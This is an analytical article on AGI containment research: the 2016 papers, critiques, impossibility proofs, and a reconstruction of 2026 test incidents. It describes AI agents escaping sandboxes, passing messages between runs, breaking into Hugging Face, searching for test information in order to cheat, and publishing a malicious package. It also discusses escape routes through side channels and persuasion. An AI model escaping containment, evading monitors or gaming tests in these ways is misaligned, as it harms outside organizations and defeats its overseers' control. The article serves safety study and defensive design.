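Babcock's slides suggest deciding who can safely see which outputs, then having the container enforce that policy. Outputs are safer if the AGI controls them less directly or has optimized them for a known purpose other than persuasion, and showing them to developers is much less risky than publishing them. This is sensible but incomplete, because an AGI might reach people through outputs that nobody thinks of as messages. It could hide text in an image or shape the graph of its own power use, and someone unaware of the danger might respond by plugging in a cable. The authors argue for this possibility by analogy with known side channels. Even the role-play doesn't test it, because tricking the gatekeeper into a release doesn't count as a win.

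Other human risks don't depend on the AI being clever. An employee might release the AGI on purpose for ideological reasons. A working prototype would also attract spies, who could weaken the container or steal a copy and run it without one. People under great stress also make more mistakes. A laboratory can screen and train the few people who need to work with the AGI, which is easier than protecting a whole company, but those people would be exposed to any trickery the AGI is capable of. These claims are plausible given ordinary security experience, though the authors offer no cases or rates.

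Ignored alarms and workarounds are less dramatic and probably more common. Suppose a tripwire goes off by mistake in 1 run out of 100, a laboratory does 1,000 runs a month, and a real escape attempt happens once in two years. The staff will see about 240 false alarms for each real one. A developer who has learned to dismiss alarms will be right nearly every time, but will miss the real attempt. Similarly, a researcher who opens a blocked connection to install a library will usually get his work done and do no harm. The authors want container builders to work with AI researchers from the start and send them prototypes to try, so that the builders learn which restrictions get in the way before somebody bypasses them.

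## How were the papers received, and have later events borne them out?

Jason Pittman, who raised the stovepiping objection, also responded to the papers in *A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment* (Pittman and Soboleski, 2018). Pittman and Soboleski thought containment research needed a shared vocabulary, so they built an ontology, which is a list of the things a subject deals with and the relations between them. It has 32 entries on five levels, and the top level consists of humans, AGIs and the digital world where they meet. Humans and AGIs can attack or defend, and a defense that comes before any attack counts as an attack. Read literally, this makes a laboratory the attacker if it builds a container before its AGI has done anything, which is what Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy advise.

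The ontology also changes the 2016 definition of containment. Pittman and Soboleski keep the aim of preventing tampering, but replace the aim of ensuring that testers' observations are accurate with that of maintaining an "equilibrium" between the agents. This change overlooks faked test results, which can occur without any visible disturbance. Pittman and Soboleski left validation of the ontology to later work.

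### Did the papers want to delay or ban AI?

Pittman and Soboleski also claim that containment researchers prefer to delay or ban advances in AI, and they cite *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. The paper recommends neither. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy want to speed up security work, and they look for restrictions that a laboratory could accept without falling behind its competitors. They also say that an AGI that had correctly learned human values could be very good for humanity.

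A second criticism is that containment research assumes a zero-sum contest, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. This is slightly better supported than the first, because the guidelines are designed for an AGI that works against its developers. But developers can prepare for such an AGI without predicting one, just as a bank locks its vault without believing that every customer is a thief. The Super Mario agent also isn't competing with anybody.

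Pittman and Soboleski prefer the philosopher Nicholas Agar's argument that people who can build a superintelligence will be equally able to solve the problems it causes. This doesn't follow, since people have built virtual machines for decades and still find ways out of them.

Pittman and Hanks (2020), in *Detecting Synthetic Phenomenology in a Contained Artificial General Intelligence*, repeated the zero-sum criticism and added that researchers treat an AGI as either contained or not contained. That is a poor description of papers with three levels of containment and a plan for partial breaches. Pittman and Hanks are more convincing when they point out that a container also separates an AGI from the instruments used to study it, which is clearly a problem for heavy containment.

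Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make narrower use of the papers in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself, and they propose four layers of defense: market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring and regulation. They cite the 2016 paper as one of several approaches to safety, and the guidelines for the idea that each agent should have its own sandbox. But agents in a market have to communicate, so Tomašev and colleagues can't forbid all contact between them the way the 2016 paper did for parallel tests. They also warn that strict containment of an individual agent may not be fully achievable.

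### Does mathematics rule containment out?

Tomašev and colleagues support that warning by citing the published version of an argument that first appeared three months after "The AGI Containment Problem". In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always correctly determines whether running a program R on an input D will harm humans, for any R and D.

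Their proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Take any program T with an input I, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Harm humans.

The new program gets to step 2 only if T stops. Running T does no harm by itself, so the new program harms humans if and only if T stops. If a procedure could always recognize harm, we could use it to determine whether T stops, for every T and I. Turing proved that impossible, so the procedure can't exist.

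The proof concerns a perfect predictor, which a laboratory doesn't need. The laboratory can refuse to run any program it can't clear. It will then block some harmless programs, but the proof doesn't rule out a checker that makes only that kind of mistake.

The proof also assumes that step 1 is safe, because a Turing machine, the abstract computer in the proof, "is isolated from the external world". All the danger comes from step 2, which requires the program to have some way to act on the world. A container is an attempt to remove that ability. Alfonseca and colleagues object that complete isolation would sacrifice the enormous benefits of a superintelligence. They may be right, but that is an argument about the drawbacks of isolation, and Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy had already made a similar one.

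Rice's theorem, a related result, implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it is superintelligent. Developers can still choose a level of containment if they have a method that works well enough on the systems they actually build, which the theorem does not rule out.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concludes that advanced AI can't be fully controlled. He accepts that developers could in theory avoid the limits set by Rice's theorem, but doubts that they will in practice. He estimates that about 1% of researchers are concerned with safety, because a large machine-learning conference may have 10,000 attendees and its safety workshop about 100. Even if these researchers were ten times as productive as the rest, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first AGI. Otherwise, he says, people would have to deal with an arbitrary AI.

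Attendance at a workshop is a rough guide to who will build an AGI. The word "arbitrary" also has a different meaning here than in the theorem, where it means that one procedure must work for every program anyone could write. A program written by careless developers is still one particular program, and others can examine it.

Yampolskiy's conclusion in 2020 mostly agrees with the papers he wrote with Babcock and Kramár. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the writer Vernor Vinge, who thought that controlling or confining a superintelligence was impossible or impractical, and agrees that containment is not a long-term solution. Yampolskiy likewise calls methods that limit an AI's abilities temporary at best. However, he analyzes the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, while the earlier papers are mainly about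 weaker systems.

"Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment" proposed containment as a temporary measure, in the hope that a safer design would replace it. Yampolskiy now thinks that even successfully teaching an AI human values would be a "pyrrhic victory", because humans are not safe either. If no safe design is possible, developers will have to keep AI contained forever.

### What became of the five proposed projects?

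*The AGI Containment Problem* ended with five suggestions for practical work:

- The detector mentioned earlier, which looks for unapproved code in a virtual machine.
- Containers assembled from existing virtual machines and sandboxes, with instructions for using them securely with common machine-learning libraries.
- Tests of those libraries, and of game emulators, for flaws that an AGI could exploit.
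- Red-team events, in which a security researcher takes the AGI's place and tries to get out.
- Debuggers that a hostile program can't escape through or mislead.

The second project comes closest to a prototype container. A year later, "Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment" still described the prototype as something that "can be built". It said that developers should supply source code, scripts and documentation, and test the prototype with graphics processors and computer clusters, but it did not include a prototype. In 2020 Pittman and Hanks wrote that there were no practical containment solutions.

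Other people have since built some of what the projects called for. The agent sandboxes that Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared adapt existing isolation software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an optional sandbox that uses the operating system. This doesn't show that the papers influenced anyone, since engineers used sandboxes and hired people to break into their own systems long before 2016.

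Laboratories now also run something like the red-team events, but with an AI as the attacker. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, describes ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to turn 898 software flaws into working attacks. The best result he lists is 157, or about 17%. "Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment" called for upper and lower bounds on such abilities. ExploitGym provides at most a lower bound, because a better-equipped agent might do more, and it measures only a related skill, because the agents are given a flaw to start from.

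### The test failures of 2026

ExploitGym was also involved in the best-documented containment failure so far. OpenAI was running difficult cybersecurity tests on agents without their usual safeguards, in sandboxes with restricted network access. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) reconstructs the events, mainly from the companies' own reports. In May, agents in separate runs began leaving one another messages in a shared service that supplied software packages. By 26 May they had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. On 27 June a monitor detected agents scanning the network, but nobody stopped the evaluation.

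Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on part of its production system and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the break-in a day later.

Raftari reports that the agents were searching for information about ExploitGym and that their messages let separate runs share credentials, techniques and requests. According to the preliminary account that Siddik summarized in July, the agents were looking for secret information so they could cheat.

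On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models reached real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but an outside company's test environment had a live internet connection, so the models didn't have to break out of anything. One model published a malicious package in the public index from which Python programmers install software. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three organizations in similar circumstances in May. Google said that Gemini stopped each time, though only after it had gained access.

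The table compares these events with the requirements and predicted subgoals in the papers.

| In the papers | In 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Block unintended channels | Agents from all three companies reached the internet from supposedly closed environments | Close |
| Isolate tests from one another | OpenAI's agents exchanged messages between runs | Close |
| Enable reliable checks | A monitor at OpenAI detected scanning, but the evaluation continued | Partial, because the check worked and people didn't act on it |
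| Support secure reset | OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, and agents set up a new message board | Partial, because the new service still let runs communicate |
| An AGI will want to pass its tests | OpenAI's agents searched outside services for information about ExploitGym | Close, though a good score was also their assigned goal |
| An AGI will want control of its environment and outside resources | Agents gained high-level access at OpenAI and entered Hugging Face's systems | Close in behavior, less clear in motive |

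### Support for the concern and for the remedy

The incidents show that testing a capable AI can harm people outside the laboratory, as the papers warned. They are weaker evidence for the theory of AI drives, because the agents' hacking tasks and reduced safeguards are enough to explain the hacking. Raftari links much of OpenAI's trouble to extremely difficult or unsolved tasks and unusually large reasoning budgets. He argues that an agent can do severe harm by persistently pursuing a narrow goal, as the Super Mario scenario also illustrates. "The AGI Containment Problem" also warned in its 2016 abstract of AGIs that copy themselves onto the internet or persuade developers to do dangerous things, but neither behavior is part of his account of the OpenAI case.

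The Anthropic and Google cases also count against the guidelines' advice to give an AI few clues about the outside world. Hiding the outside world may make an escape less likely, but it can make a leak more harmful, because a model that thinks every target is simulated has no reason to hold back from a real one. In both companies' tests, a fictional target shared its name with a real organization. One of Anthropic's models stopped when it recognized that its target was real.

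There is much less evidence about the remedy. OpenAI had what looks like defense in depth, with sandboxes, network restrictions and monitoring, but the shared package service was a single weak point. It could make internet requests for the agents and store their messages, which defeated both the network restrictions and the separation between runs, much like the shared flaw in the worked example above. This supports the advice to combine dissimilar protections, but it doesn't show that a container built that way would have contained the agents.

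OpenAI also had 45 days to act, from 26 May, when people there had already noticed forbidden internet access, to 10 July. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy had argued that light containment only has to hold until developers notice a breakthrough, but they should have added that somebody must then stop the run.

The incidents also don't show how often containers work, because a test that stays contained rarely makes the news. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 sessions and found three incidents, or about 1 in 47,000. This isn't a failure rate for containers, because many of the sessions may have had no route to a real target. The review also left out some sessions, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, among them.

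### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by security researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, treats the OpenAI breach as a failure of implementation. It argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, the way an operating system treats an ordinary program, and enforce security rules from outside it. Before each action, a trusted program called a reference monitor would check it against a written policy. At OpenAI, the package service gave the agents a way around the restrictions on direct connections.

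This is close to the 2016 position, and both works draw on the older security principle of least privilege, giving a program only the permissions it needs. The position is also hard to refute, because one can blame almost any breach on the implementation. An example of such a system containing comparable agents would make the case much stronger. Still, outside rules have one clear advantage over training a model to behave. If the enforcement works, narrowing the list of permitted actions can't permit anything new, while retraining a model to fix one fault may introduce another.

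Writing the rules is harder now than it looked in 2016. An AGI under test could in principle do without outside access, but a working agent needs different permissions for each task, and users describe those tasks in ordinary language. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls translating these descriptions into enforceable rules an open problem. Raftari points out that cybersecurity tests add another difficulty, because the rules may permit an attack on a simulated server but forbid the same attack on a real one.

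Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after its disclosure. According to Raftari, the company later described stronger isolation for high-risk sandboxes, checks before each test, and classifiers that block suspicious actions, end the task and alert staff. These classifiers work much like tripwires. Anthropic also checks that its test tasks can be solved, which removes one reason for a model to break out. The papers propose no such check and concentrate on blocking escape routes.

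Raftari thinks a laboratory should trust a whole configuration, including the model, its tools and credentials, the shared services and the network, rather than a sandbox alone. The laboratory would verify the boundary before and during each run, and after a problem it would need new evidence before resuming tests. This is sensible, because a sandbox that held one model may not hold a stronger one, or even the same model with access to a new service. But his framework is a proposal that still needs testing.

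Siddik reports that when Hugging Face staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety guardrails blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy had planned how developers would detect a breach and shut the AI down, but had not considered what its victims would need if it got out.
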